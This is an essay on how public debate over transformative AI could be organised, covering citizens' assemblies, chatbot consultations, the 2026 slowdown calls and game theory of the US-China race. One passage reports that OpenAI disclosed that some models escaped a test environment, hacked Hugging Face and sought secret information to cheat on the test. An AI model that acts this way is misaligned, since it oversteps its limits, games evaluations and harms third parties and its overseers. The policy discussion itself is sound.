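# Public debate over transformative AI: how it could be organised, and whether journalism can inform it in time

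## What is being decided, who decides, and what a public debate could add

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all mental tasks. AI could be transformative without being superintelligent, for example if it did most office work cheaply but no better than a competent clerk. Politicians use "superintelligence" more loosely. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that the American and Chinese presidents had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so headlines about superintelligence may refer to ordinary AI such as chatbots.

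A few frontier companies, including Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google, build the most capable AI models. Their managers and a few officials in Washington and Beijing face the key decisions about advanced AI, meaning choices that are difficult or impossible to reverse. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 17 Nobel laureates, called on "economists, policymakers and technology leaders" to steer the technology. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore noted that this list leaves out society, which the statement mentions once, as a beneficiary.

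### The key decisions and who holds them

The decision with the widest consequences may be whether to let AI systems do AI research. Quartz reported that Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro warned in June 2026 that AI systems might soon design their own successors, a process they called "full recursive self-improvement". By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the process had begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He said companies should pursue this "very carefully, if at all". Each company now decides for itself how much of its research to hand over to AI, and it can hand over the work gradually and without an announcement, as engineers delegate one task after another.

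Companies also choose whether to train a stronger model and whether to release it. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would slow development of Astra, then its newest model, because of cybersecurity concerns (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Governments have some influence over these decisions. The United States, for example, restricts sales of the most advanced chips to China, which affects who can train which models. But in September, Anthropic's public policy chief, Sarah Heck, was still asking for a national law to require testing of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones.

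Another decision is what values to build in. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new "constitution" for Claude, a document about how the model should behave. Landemore points out that a small internal team wrote it, with input from the model itself and a handful of outside experts. The tens of millions of people who talk to Claude had no part in it.

Who decides whether to slow down AI development depends on how widely the slowdown would apply. A single company can slow down on its own, and David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science advisers, told the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", according to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). An agreement among rivals is legally harder, because antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants the US government to grant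 a waiver for such an agreement, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). A worldwide slowdown would also need the Chinese government's agreement.

Heads of state decide what treaty to seek, though the US Senate must consent to any formal treaty. The possible terms range from an emergency telephone line to a binding limit on AI development. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while President Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

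A few scientists also have influence without formal authority, because the companies depend on them and can hardly replace them. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had openly criticised. Any deal the companies strike with one another or with Washington may also have to satisfy these scientists. Even counting them, very few people are making the decisions, and the public did not choose them.

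### The calls to slow down in 2026

The argument over pace was well under way before the autumn. In July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a closed-off test environment, got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts code for software developers. OpenAI said the models were looking for secret information they could use to cheat on the test, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (2026).

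On 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Stan (2026) counted 1,134 signatures at launch in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and a later copy of the letter has 1,386. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories argue that competition keeps every company and country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop such tools. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one. Some later summaries described the letter as a call for an international slowdown, which goes further than its text.

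Amodei himself went further in an essay on 12 September. Four days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, had accused both his former employers of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, and he proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors with employee-like access to its AI systems, much as some banks have regulators working alongside their staff. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He added that pacing did not mean halting. He hoped for an extra year or two to make models safer before they reached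 critical levels of capability.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces his post, which contains one firm promise, to admit independent evaluators as Anthropic had. Neither man committed his company to anything else. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also backed the proposal, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*. Others suspected self-interest. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya read the essay as a case for concentrating power in Anthropic, and Sacks reminded both companies that they faced large product-liability claims if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack. By October, Altman was taking OpenAI's staff through three competing proposals for pacing, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*.

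Neither Washington nor Beijing offered to be the first to slow down. "Whoever wins AI, wins," Trump said on 13 September, and House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that emergency legislation would lose the race to China. Amodei had also urged the United States to keep its chip restrictions on China, and the Chinese foreign ministry responded by deploring "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", as Castillo and Chan (2026) reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*. European governments said that halting AI was not an option, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, considers the White House isolated in resisting ground rules, and Xi does call for safeguards and human control, but that falls well short of offering to slow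 down. Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, attribute the deadlock to each government's fear that its own restraint would give the other an advantage.

### What a debate could do

Amodei writes that "society must have a say" in how people use the technology and counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of pacing. Having a say could mean at least three things.

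A public debate could inform the people who make decisions about AI. They may not know what others want from AI, or what it is doing in workplaces and homes they never see. A good argument can inform them equally well whether one person makes it or a million do, and the debate succeeds in this role if it leads a well-meaning decision-maker to choose differently.

A public debate could lend legitimacy, so that people who dislike a decision still have reason to accept it. Whether it does depends heavily on who takes part. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects to Amodei's plan on similar grounds, arguing that the dangers are global and that a system that shuts out large parts of the world will struggle to win legitimacy or to verify compliance.

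Public debate could also restrain the powerful. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei naming AI companies themselves as a risk, since they control the data centres, have the greatest expertise and in some cases are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users. Debate restrains a company or a government only where the public can take something away from it, such as votes, customers, permits or staff. Brockman's cancelled donation is a small example, in which at least part of the pressure came from employees.

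These purposes can work against each other. A company might carefully consult the public on a matter it has already settled. It would learn something and gain some legitimacy, and critics would then find the company harder to restrain. A leaked memo, by contrast, may stop a plan within days without any deliberation outside the company.

### One question, asked in four ways

Take the question "Should the law let companies use AI systems to design their successors?" The answer depends in part on how one asks.

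In an opinion poll, a random sample of perhaps 1,000 adults choose yes, no or don't know within seconds. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about three percentage points either way, so the pollster learns fairly accurately how the population would answer without time to think. Those answers may reveal very little if most people have never come across the question before.

A mass consultation collects the views of a very large number of people, who need not talk to one another. A company could put the question to every user of its chatbot, let them reply at length and have a model sort the replies. Anthropic did something similar over one week in 2025, when an AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped for from it. Such an exercise can reveal worries that pollsters would not have thought to list. But its size does not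 make it representative, because it leaves out people who avoid Claude.

In a deliberative poll, the organisers survey a random sample, give its members balanced briefing papers, let them argue in small groups and question experts, and then ask the same question again. The members don't have to reach agreement or draft anything. Suppose 60% say no beforehand and 45% say no afterwards. The second figure is an estimate of considered opinion, the view people hold after hearing evidence and counter-arguments, and the 15-point gap shows how much the first figure depended on people not having heard them.

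Members of a citizens' assembly have to draft recommendations. Organisers choose them by lot (sortition) so that the group mirrors the population in traits such as age, sex and region. Members hear evidence, usually over several weekends, deliberate, and vote on the recommendations. Instead of a plain yes or no, they may well answer "yes, provided that an outside evaluator can halt the work", which is more useful to a legislator than a percentage. The drawback is that by the end the members know far more than the people they mirror, who may not recognise the conclusion as their own.

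### Too early, then too late

All four methods assume there is a time when people know enough to answer and their answer can still change something. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge doubted that such a time comes easily, a problem now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, it is easy to control, but nobody knows its effects. By the time the effects are plain, industries and habits have grown up around it, and control has become slow and expensive. He gave the example of a royal commission in the early years of motoring, which thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

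Amodei's account of how he changed his mind follows the same pattern. When campaigners called for a six-month pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense, because the models of the day were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now calls current models a "gold mine of insight", but fears that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet. If he is right, the useful period began only recently and could be short. A sceptic may reply that his company spent those three years building AI models, so it has every reason to consider the early warnings premature.

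Collingridge wrote about ignorance that everyone shares, but with AI, the companies already have some of the missing knowledge. Even Sacks, a presidential adviser, told Altman and Amodei, "I don't see what you see in the lab."

It therefore helps to measure lead time, which is how long before a decision the public learns of it. Suppose a company's board will choose on 30 June whether to let an AI system run its research programme. If the company announces this on 1 April, the lead time is 90 days. If a newspaper publishes the plan on 20 June, it is ten days. If an employee resigns and reveals the decision on 14 July, it is minus 14 days. Only the first case leaves time for a 60-day online consultation, and none leaves time for a nine-month citizens' assembly.

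Decisions in 2026 covered much of this range. On 14 September, the Associated Press reported that Trump and Xi would probably discuss AI governance on the 24th, which gave the public at least ten days' notice. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in the same essay that announced them, so the public had no advance notice. Altman said that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks", when outsiders knew little of the discussion. The public heard of the understanding on military AI only after the two presidents had reached it. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello.

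### Where the positions part

Landemore, Tang and others want citizens' assemblies and mass consultations to shape the key decisions. Their opponents see no need for a new public process because they think elections, legislatures, experts and markets already convey the public's wishes to decision-makers. Some, like Johnson, add that haste or delay in the wrong place would give China the lead. Advocates of journalism reply to both sides that people cannot debate a choice they have not heard of, so reporters and critics must first report what developers discuss among themselves. Doubters question how independent those reporters and critics are of the companies. Much of this disagreement is about facts: whether public opinion about AI is firm enough to guide decisions, whether citizens who deliberate reach judgements worth following, how early inside information gets out, whether debate preceded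 decisions about earlier technologies, and whether it can finish in time for decisions about AI.

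## The case for citizens' assemblies and mass consultation

Advocates of public deliberation argue first that the key decisions raise questions that technical expertise can't settle. An engineer can estimate how likely a new model is to escape its test environment, but her training doesn't tell her how much of that danger a nurse in Manila should accept in return for cheaper medicines. The nurse knows as much about that as the engineer does, and has to live with the answer.

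Siu (2025) notes in *Let the Public Govern AI* that a few people now answer questions about AI on the public's behalf, often behind closed doors. Opinion polls only partly correct this. Americans want regulation, but Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls indicate only broadly which rules they want and which level of government they want to set them.

### Landemore's three tiers

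Landemore's August 2026 plan is a hurried version of an older one. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) proposed that the United Nations commission a global assembly to agree on limits for AI and draft a universal bill of rights. Local assemblies would meet alongside it and write policies for their own countries. Landemore still thinks a worldwide, in-person process would be best, but she doubts there is time for it. Her new plan therefore starts with the quickest method and uses slower ones to correct the result.

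The first tier is a consultation run through chatbots. By June 2026 ChatGPT had more than a billion monthly users, and Meta AI and Google's Gemini had around a billion each. No government or broadcaster has had two-way contact with so many people at once. The chatbots would ask their users what they want AI to do for them, what it should never be allowed to do and who should govern it. AI models would then condense the replies into a short statement that most people could accept. Landemore calls this statement a global constitution for AI and expects an interim draft within months. Organisers could also publish results by region, which might show that people in the West stress personal privacy while many Africans and Indians care more about their countries' control over data.

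No other method would reach so many people so soon, but the companies would be running it. OpenAI would use ChatGPT to ask people what the company must never do, and might then use its own model to summarise their answers. Landemore concedes that a document based on an unrepresentative part of humanity would have limited legitimacy. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions for men, and that later generations corrected the exclusion without discarding the constitutions. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because American women waited more than 130 years for a constitutional right to vote, and the framers were not a company drafting rules for its own product. Landemore's safeguard against company control comes at the end of her plan, when the United Nations would convene the final assembly.

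Summarising hundreds of millions of replies is also difficult. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist, which compared 25 frontier models with a survey of values in 88 countries. Some models were more secular or more individualist than any of those countries, and such a model could bias a summary without anyone noticing. She suggests using several models that argue with one another, so that outsiders can check the record of their disagreements, though she admits that a few companies would still control them all. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* sets a stricter standard, under which people could trace a summary back to the original comments and contest it if it misrepresented them. If 100 million people replied and 2% of them raised the same unexpected fear, a summary might leave it out, and without a way to trace the summary, those two million people could not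 find out why.

Even an accurate summary of consultation responses would report only what people think before anyone has disagreed with them. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* warns that too much automation may make deliberation smoother but remove the friction that makes it valuable.

Landemore's second tier would restore some of that friction. People would meet online and talk in real time, with AI facilitators to keep the discussion going. They would test the recommendations in the first draft, replace those that failed and supply reasons that other people could judge. This would take more organising and time than a consultation, but Landemore thinks it would still fit a short timeline. Meta ran something similar in 2022, when it brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups to discuss harassment in its virtual-reality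 service. Such groups have no official mandate, however, and are likely to miss people without a good internet connection or a free afternoon.

Some people who do attend may have less influence than others. The American political scientist Lynn Sanders raised this objection to deliberation in general in *Against Deliberation* (1997). She drew on studies of American juries, in which men and people with higher-status jobs tended to talk more, and jurors were more likely to pick a white man as their foreman. She also argued that listeners tend to find people reasonable when they speak calmly and in general terms, and to discount those who speak with anger or from personal experience, who are often already worse off. A group looking for common ground may also treat a minority's grievance as a distraction. Sanders preferred testimony, in which people tell others their own perspective without having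 to reach agreement.

Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, has tried to address the difficulty through design. In a talk transcribed on archive.tw, Tang describes an online deliberation with 44 tables of ten people. Software at each table showed a transcript, reminded quiet people to speak up and limited interruptions to five seconds. The only rule was that each table had to find ideas everyone could live with, and the organisers took up only those ideas.

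The software addresses Sanders's objection about who talks, but the rule may worsen the other problems Sanders raises. Tang seems to think it is good that the most drastic proposals never get beyond the table. But a proposal can seem drastic because only one person in ten has suffered the harm that prompted it. An organiser who took Sanders seriously would publish the rejected proposals as well.

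The third tier would take years. Countries and regions would hold citizens' assemblies on the main questions, with referendums where possible, and a global citizens' assembly would then ratify, amend or replace the earlier drafts. Governments would have to give the process official standing, public money and a promise to act on the results, none of which a company can supply. Referendums would also give a vote to everyone not chosen by lottery. Formats could vary from place to place. In an interview on the website of Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang expected local meetings to keep their own forms, such as the New England town meeting or the Indian village assembly. The European Union tried a continental version in 2021–22, with four panels of 200 randomly selected citizens and a multilingual website that had five million visitors, according to Landemore and colleagues.

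A global assembly would still have no authority over anyone. If a lottery chose its members in proportion to each country's population, about 40 of every 1,000 would be American and about 170 Chinese. The assembly would represent the world's population well, but an American senator could reasonably ask why it should tell a company in San Francisco what to do.

Landemore accepts that no court would enforce its constitution. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments invoke and campaigners cite, and says states that flout the declaration suffer some damage to their reputation. States that refused to take part would also risk losing access to joint safety research and favourable deals on chips. That threat might well work on a mid-sized European country, but it is weaker against the United States, which restricts who may buy the most advanced chips. Landemore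 does not promise that states would obey, since she says many signatories violate the Universal Declaration daily, but she argues that a coalition with a written norm has more leverage than one without.

What happens after an assembly disbands also matters. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy dwells too much on temporary assemblies and too little on the enduring publics that shape how people act together. A disbanded assembly can't punish a minister who ignores it, whereas a trade union can do so year after year. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam look at online participation schemes from the Obama administration and Singapore, and warn that such platforms can also attract plenty of activity without giving anyone real influence.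 For assemblies, Landemore and colleagues suggested a partial remedy in 2023, which was to give former members a place in the body that runs the process. DemocracyNext adds that members leave better able to deliberate, a skill they can use at work or in local politics.

### Five templates for a worldwide discussion

Organisers have more modest options than Landemore's. In 2024 Connected by Data, a British non-profit, set out five templates for involving citizens around the world. The first attaches a panel of citizens to existing AI summits and scientific reports, to review what ministers and experts produce. The second is an independent global assembly. The third is a series of dialogues in different parts of the world. The fourth uses software to gather and sort the views of very large numbers of people, much as in Landemore's first tier. The fifth adds AI to the agenda of existing deliberations.

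The templates differ most in whether decision-makers are expecting the results. A panel attached to a summit has a deadline and an audience of ministers, but the ministers largely choose the subject. An independent assembly can ask whether anyone should build superintelligence at all, but must then find somebody willing to listen. Dialogues held separately in many places can suit local customs, though the organisers may struggle to combine a town meeting's vote in Vermont with a village's consensus in Kerala. Software reaches the most people, but they have less chance to change one another's minds than in the other formats.

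Adding AI to the agenda of another citizens' assembly is probably the cheapest option, since someone else has already paid for the lottery and the staff. One suitable host may be the global assembly described in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025), which reported that organisers were setting it up with climate as its first subject. The paper calls the assembly an "institution", which suggests it may be permanent. Patel and Wilson hope it could bring public voices into a debate that nationalism dominates. Connected by Data has since become interim secretariat of Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for assemblies in international AI governance.

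Landemore's plan effectively uses three of the templates in sequence, first software, then local assemblies, then a global assembly. It is more robust than any of them alone, because if the process ended early, there would still be a draft. But it depends on companies, national governments and the United Nations each agreeing to do their part, whereas a summit panel needs one willing host.

### Which questions to give to citizens

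Whatever the format, citizens can usefully decide only some questions about AI. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) separates four tasks that people often lump together as AI governance. An assembly is well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will bear, because those questions need slow debate about goals. It is poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires specialists, speed and sometimes information that would be dangerous to spread. An emergency response must also be quick, but an assembly can decide beforehand what officials may do. Afterwards, citizens can judge whether officials stayed within those limits.

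The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 shows how the division might work. A year earlier, 150 citizens could have decided how soon a company must tell the public about such an event and who may order it to switch a model off. They could now be judging whether OpenAI had complied. Tracing how the models reached Hugging Face would not be their job.

The division is harder to apply to the pace of AI development, because values and technical estimates are mixed together. Suppose an assembly lets companies use AI systems to design new ones as long as the chance of losing control stays below one in 10,000. Nobody can reliably measure that chance, so the experts who estimate it would in effect decide. The assembly would do better to base its limit on something people can observe, such as whether an outside evaluator has the power to halt the work. Landemore's chatbot questions avoid this problem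 because they are so general, but the answers may be too general to guide a particular choice.

### The race as a stag hunt

In September 2026 Landemore and Tang proposed a more ambitious use for assemblies, which was to help rival powers slow down together. They describe two nested races, one among American companies and the other between the United States and China. Companies and officials who resist binding rules at home say that China would win, and they would lose their best excuse if the race between the two countries ended.

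Landemore and Tang think both races look more like a stag hunt than the prisoner's dilemma many people take them for. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if both had cooperated. In a stag hunt, named after a parable of Rousseau's, hunters can bring down a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, which is a smaller but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather have a share of the stag, so a hunter leaves only after losing trust in the others. The stag stands for a pace slow enough to make AI safe, and the hare for the lead that a company or country gains by racing on alone.

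An invented example shows why the difference matters. A shared slowdown is worth 6 to each country, winning the race is worth 10, and losing is worth 0. A catastrophe in which AI escapes control and ruins everyone is also worth 0. A country that races alone is sure to beat its rival, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. Both governments believe that any race, by one country or both, carries a 50% chance of catastrophe. Racing alone is then worth 5 to the country that does it, and racing together is worth 2.5 to each. The table lists the American payoff first.

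| 50% chance of catastrophe | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US paces | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |
| US races | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 |

If China paces, the United States gets 6 by pacing and 5 by racing, so it should pace. If China races, the United States gets 0 by pacing and 2.5 by racing, so it should race. China faces the same choice. This is a stag hunt, and it has two stable outcomes (Nash equilibria), in which neither country gains by changing course alone. Both governments might instead put the chance of catastrophe at only 20%.

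| 20% chance of catastrophe | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US paces | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| US races | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

The United States and China now each do better by racing, whatever the other does. They end up with 4 each although both would prefer 6, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Only the governments' estimate of the danger has changed. With these payoffs, the game switches at an estimated danger of 40%, where racing alone is worth exactly 6.

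*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that a perceived 10% chance of catastrophe might be enough to keep both sides in an agreement. The estimate assumes that each side values victory at about one and a half times the existing balance of power, and that the first to defect has at most a 75% chance of winning. Defecting is then worth at most about 1.125 times the existing balance (1.5 × 0.75), so a roughly 11% chance of catastrophe cancels the gain. The threshold would be lower if victory were less certain or less attractive.

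### Whether the United States and China are in a stag hunt

Landemore and Tang's first premise is therefore a claim about what two governments believe and want. Theorists disagree about it largely because they count different dangers. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. On that measure, a country that slows down alone becomes less secure, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma. The formula leaves out catastrophe because the paper treats domination by a rival as an immediate danger and loss of control as a later one. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) includes the dangers of superintelligence, among them war, loss of control and political upheaval at home. It argues that if their probability is more than negligible, both countries would prefer that neither build superintelligence. The race is then a "trust dilemma",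 in which, as in the stag hunt, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable outcomes. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, likewise call mutual restraint the rational choice for each state.

These arguments are about what governments ought to conclude, but Trump's public remarks suggest that he has reached a different conclusion. Asked in September about a slowdown, he said that America was leading China and that he wanted "to keep it that way", as Hendrix (2026) reports in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*. A government that is confident of its lead may not be in a prisoner's dilemma either. If the United States had an 80% chance of winning a two-sided race, instead of the even odds in the second table, the race would be worth 6.4 to it (80% of 8). That is more than the 6 it would get from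 a shared slowdown, so it would rather both countries raced than both slowed down.

Game theorists call a game in which both players feel this way "deadlock". In the laboratory race of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each round had deadlock payoffs: each player got 2 if both developed AI unsafely and 1 if both developed it safely. But unsafe play also built up a risk of disaster. Once that risk could exceed about 13% over the whole race, the players would do better on average if both always played safe, even though unsafe play still had the higher payoff in any single round. A government that judges each product launch separately could likewise overlook the risk that builds up across launches.

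The gap between the rivals also matters in theory. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) sorts possible races by that gap and by how bad each side believes a catastrophe would be. In some races, both sides would pause if they could trust each other. In others, both keep racing even though they admit that the race will probably end in catastrophe, because they fear the rival's head start more. In still others, the leader pauses, or the danger is so great that neither side sees any point in racing. So the stag hunt is one of several possibilities, and the two governments may move from one to another as their models improve or as they become more afraid of them.

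The stag hunt fits American and Chinese behaviour better on narrow matters than on the pace of AI development. The two presidents have agreed to set up a safety channel, and Bessent says both want humans involved in military decisions. Neither has much to gain by breaking such an understanding first. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States can have a security interest in making AI safer without trusting China or slowing its own development. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* would postpone red lines and limits on releases until gradual confidence-building has restored a minimum of trust. Restoring that trust might take years, and Amodei hopes that pacing will gain only one or two.

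### An assembly as witness

Landemore and Tang's second premise is that players in a stag hunt need assurance more than coercion. In the first table, the United States should pace only if it thinks China is at least 71% likely to pace too. (If q is that likelihood, pacing is worth 6q and racing is worth 5q + 2.5(1 − q), and the two are equal when q is 5/7.) If the danger were 80% instead of 50%, a 20% likelihood would be enough. Fear of AI can therefore partly replace confidence in a rival. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, also argues that restraint depends on confidence that the other side is constrained, but would get that confidence from shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

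Landemore and Tang say assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides find credible. Verification would also help in a prisoner's dilemma, so this part of their case would hold even if that were the right game. Suppose inspectors can catch a country that races in secret, early enough for its rival to race as well. Under the payoffs in the second table, the cheat then gets 4 if caught and 8 if not. If the chance of getting caught exceeds one half, the cheat's average payoff is below the 6 from a shared slowdown. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) builds a fuller model with the same ordering of payoffs and points out that a cheat caught late loses less, so deterrence then requires more monitoring. But in a deadlock, even perfect monitoring would not make both governments want to slow down.

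The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could do some of the verifying. Landemore and Tang object that the companies would hire these evaluators and set the risk thresholds themselves, which would give a rival company little reason to feel reassured and a rival government even less. As a remedy, they propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

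An assembly of lay people could not inspect a data centre. Its members would have to rely on inspectors, as jurors rely on forensic scientists, and say whether they believed the evidence. This is close to the review task that Xiyue considers suitable for citizens. Their review might make the evidence more credible to others. For example, a Chinese official who distrusts an evaluator engaged by Anthropic might trust the evaluator's evidence more after 1,000 people drawn by lot, some of them Chinese, had questioned the evaluator in public.

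But organisers could hardly recruit those Chinese members without Beijing's permission, and Washington would suspect that Beijing had chosen or coached them. Both governments would also hesitate to let inspectors discuss their most advanced AI in front of people from dozens of countries. International inspectors already check nuclear agreements without a citizens' assembly, so Landemore and Tang need a reason to think that lay members would add trust that a professional agency could not earn. Witnesses also cannot stop a breach, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that agreements based on verification alone would become unstable if states believed that a rival could gain by suddenly defecting.

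If American leaders prefer the race, an assembly would have to change what they want. *The Manhattan Trap* expresses doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake. But voters can change a politician's payoffs, so an American assembly that endorsed a slowdown and persuaded enough voters could give a president a political reason to seek one, which foreign inspectors could not.

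## The case that no new public process is needed

Voters can put pressure on a president without an assembly, by writing to their representatives, joining a campaign or voting for somebody else. Some campaigners think that is enough, because they believe the public has already rejected superintelligence and politicians only need pressure to act on it. Others would leave the key decisions to experts and elected governments. Accelerationists, who want companies to build AI as fast as possible, trust markets and national competition to set the pace and regard talk of catastrophe as organised alarmism.

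### The public has already answered

The campaign group ControlAI wants to use existing democratic institutions to get governments to ban superintelligence. Its paper *The Direct Institutional Plan* proposes drafting policies, then informing everyone with a part in the democratic process, from legislators and civil servants to journalists, and persuading them to take a public stand. ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* contrasts this with plans to move "responsible" people into influential posts at AI companies and in government without consulting citizens.

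The group has tried its method mainly in Britain, where it began in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recalls MPs and staff warning her that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed one that cites scientists and company heads who consider the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and asks for binding rules on the most powerful systems. The first ten signatures took the most work. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing their colleagues to the group.

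ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* now lists more than 125 lawmakers in Britain and more than 30 in Canada as supporters. In September 2026, over 70 MPs and peers went further and asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back a bill to ban superintelligence in Britain, but the government refused (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

Campaigns like ControlAI's have changed the law before. In 2005 Friends of the Earth began campaigning for a binding British climate law. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, 412 MPs signed a supporting motion, and the Climate Change Act became law three and a half years after the launch. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza and a co-author compare ControlAI's campaign with that one and seven others, and conclude that it has won over parliamentarians about as fast as any of them. They acknowledge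 that they both belong to a group that works with ControlAI.

But their figures suggest that public pressure had little to do with ControlAI's success. Its British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which directly won perhaps five to ten of the 125 supporters. Briefings won most of the others, and about 48% of the politicians who had not already backed the campaign signed after a meeting. That is impressive, but those politicians had heard only one side, and nobody knows how many would have signed with an opponent in the room. ControlAI also says that most lawmakers have never heard of superintelligent AI or its risks. If so, most voters are unlikely to have a settled view.

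Campaigners can also pressure a company directly. On 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories charge that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement "yet races to build it first", and that it uses its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers also charge that Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitments in February and lobbied to weaken safety bills.

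The heads of ControlAI signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded an accelerationist movement. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything". Such a wide range of critics is harder for Anthropic to dismiss, but it limits what they can ask for. They could agree to "reject" the company's attempt to amass power, but could hardly have agreed on whether anyone should build superintelligence or who should decide.

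### What "strong public buy-in" would require

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on dangers from advanced technology, published the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. They include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

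The institute's co-founder, Anthony Aguirre, complained that no AI developer had asked humanity whether this was all right. "We did – and they think it's unacceptable," he says in Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026). He was referring to a poll that covered only Americans, 64% of whom wanted to wait for scientific agreement on safety.

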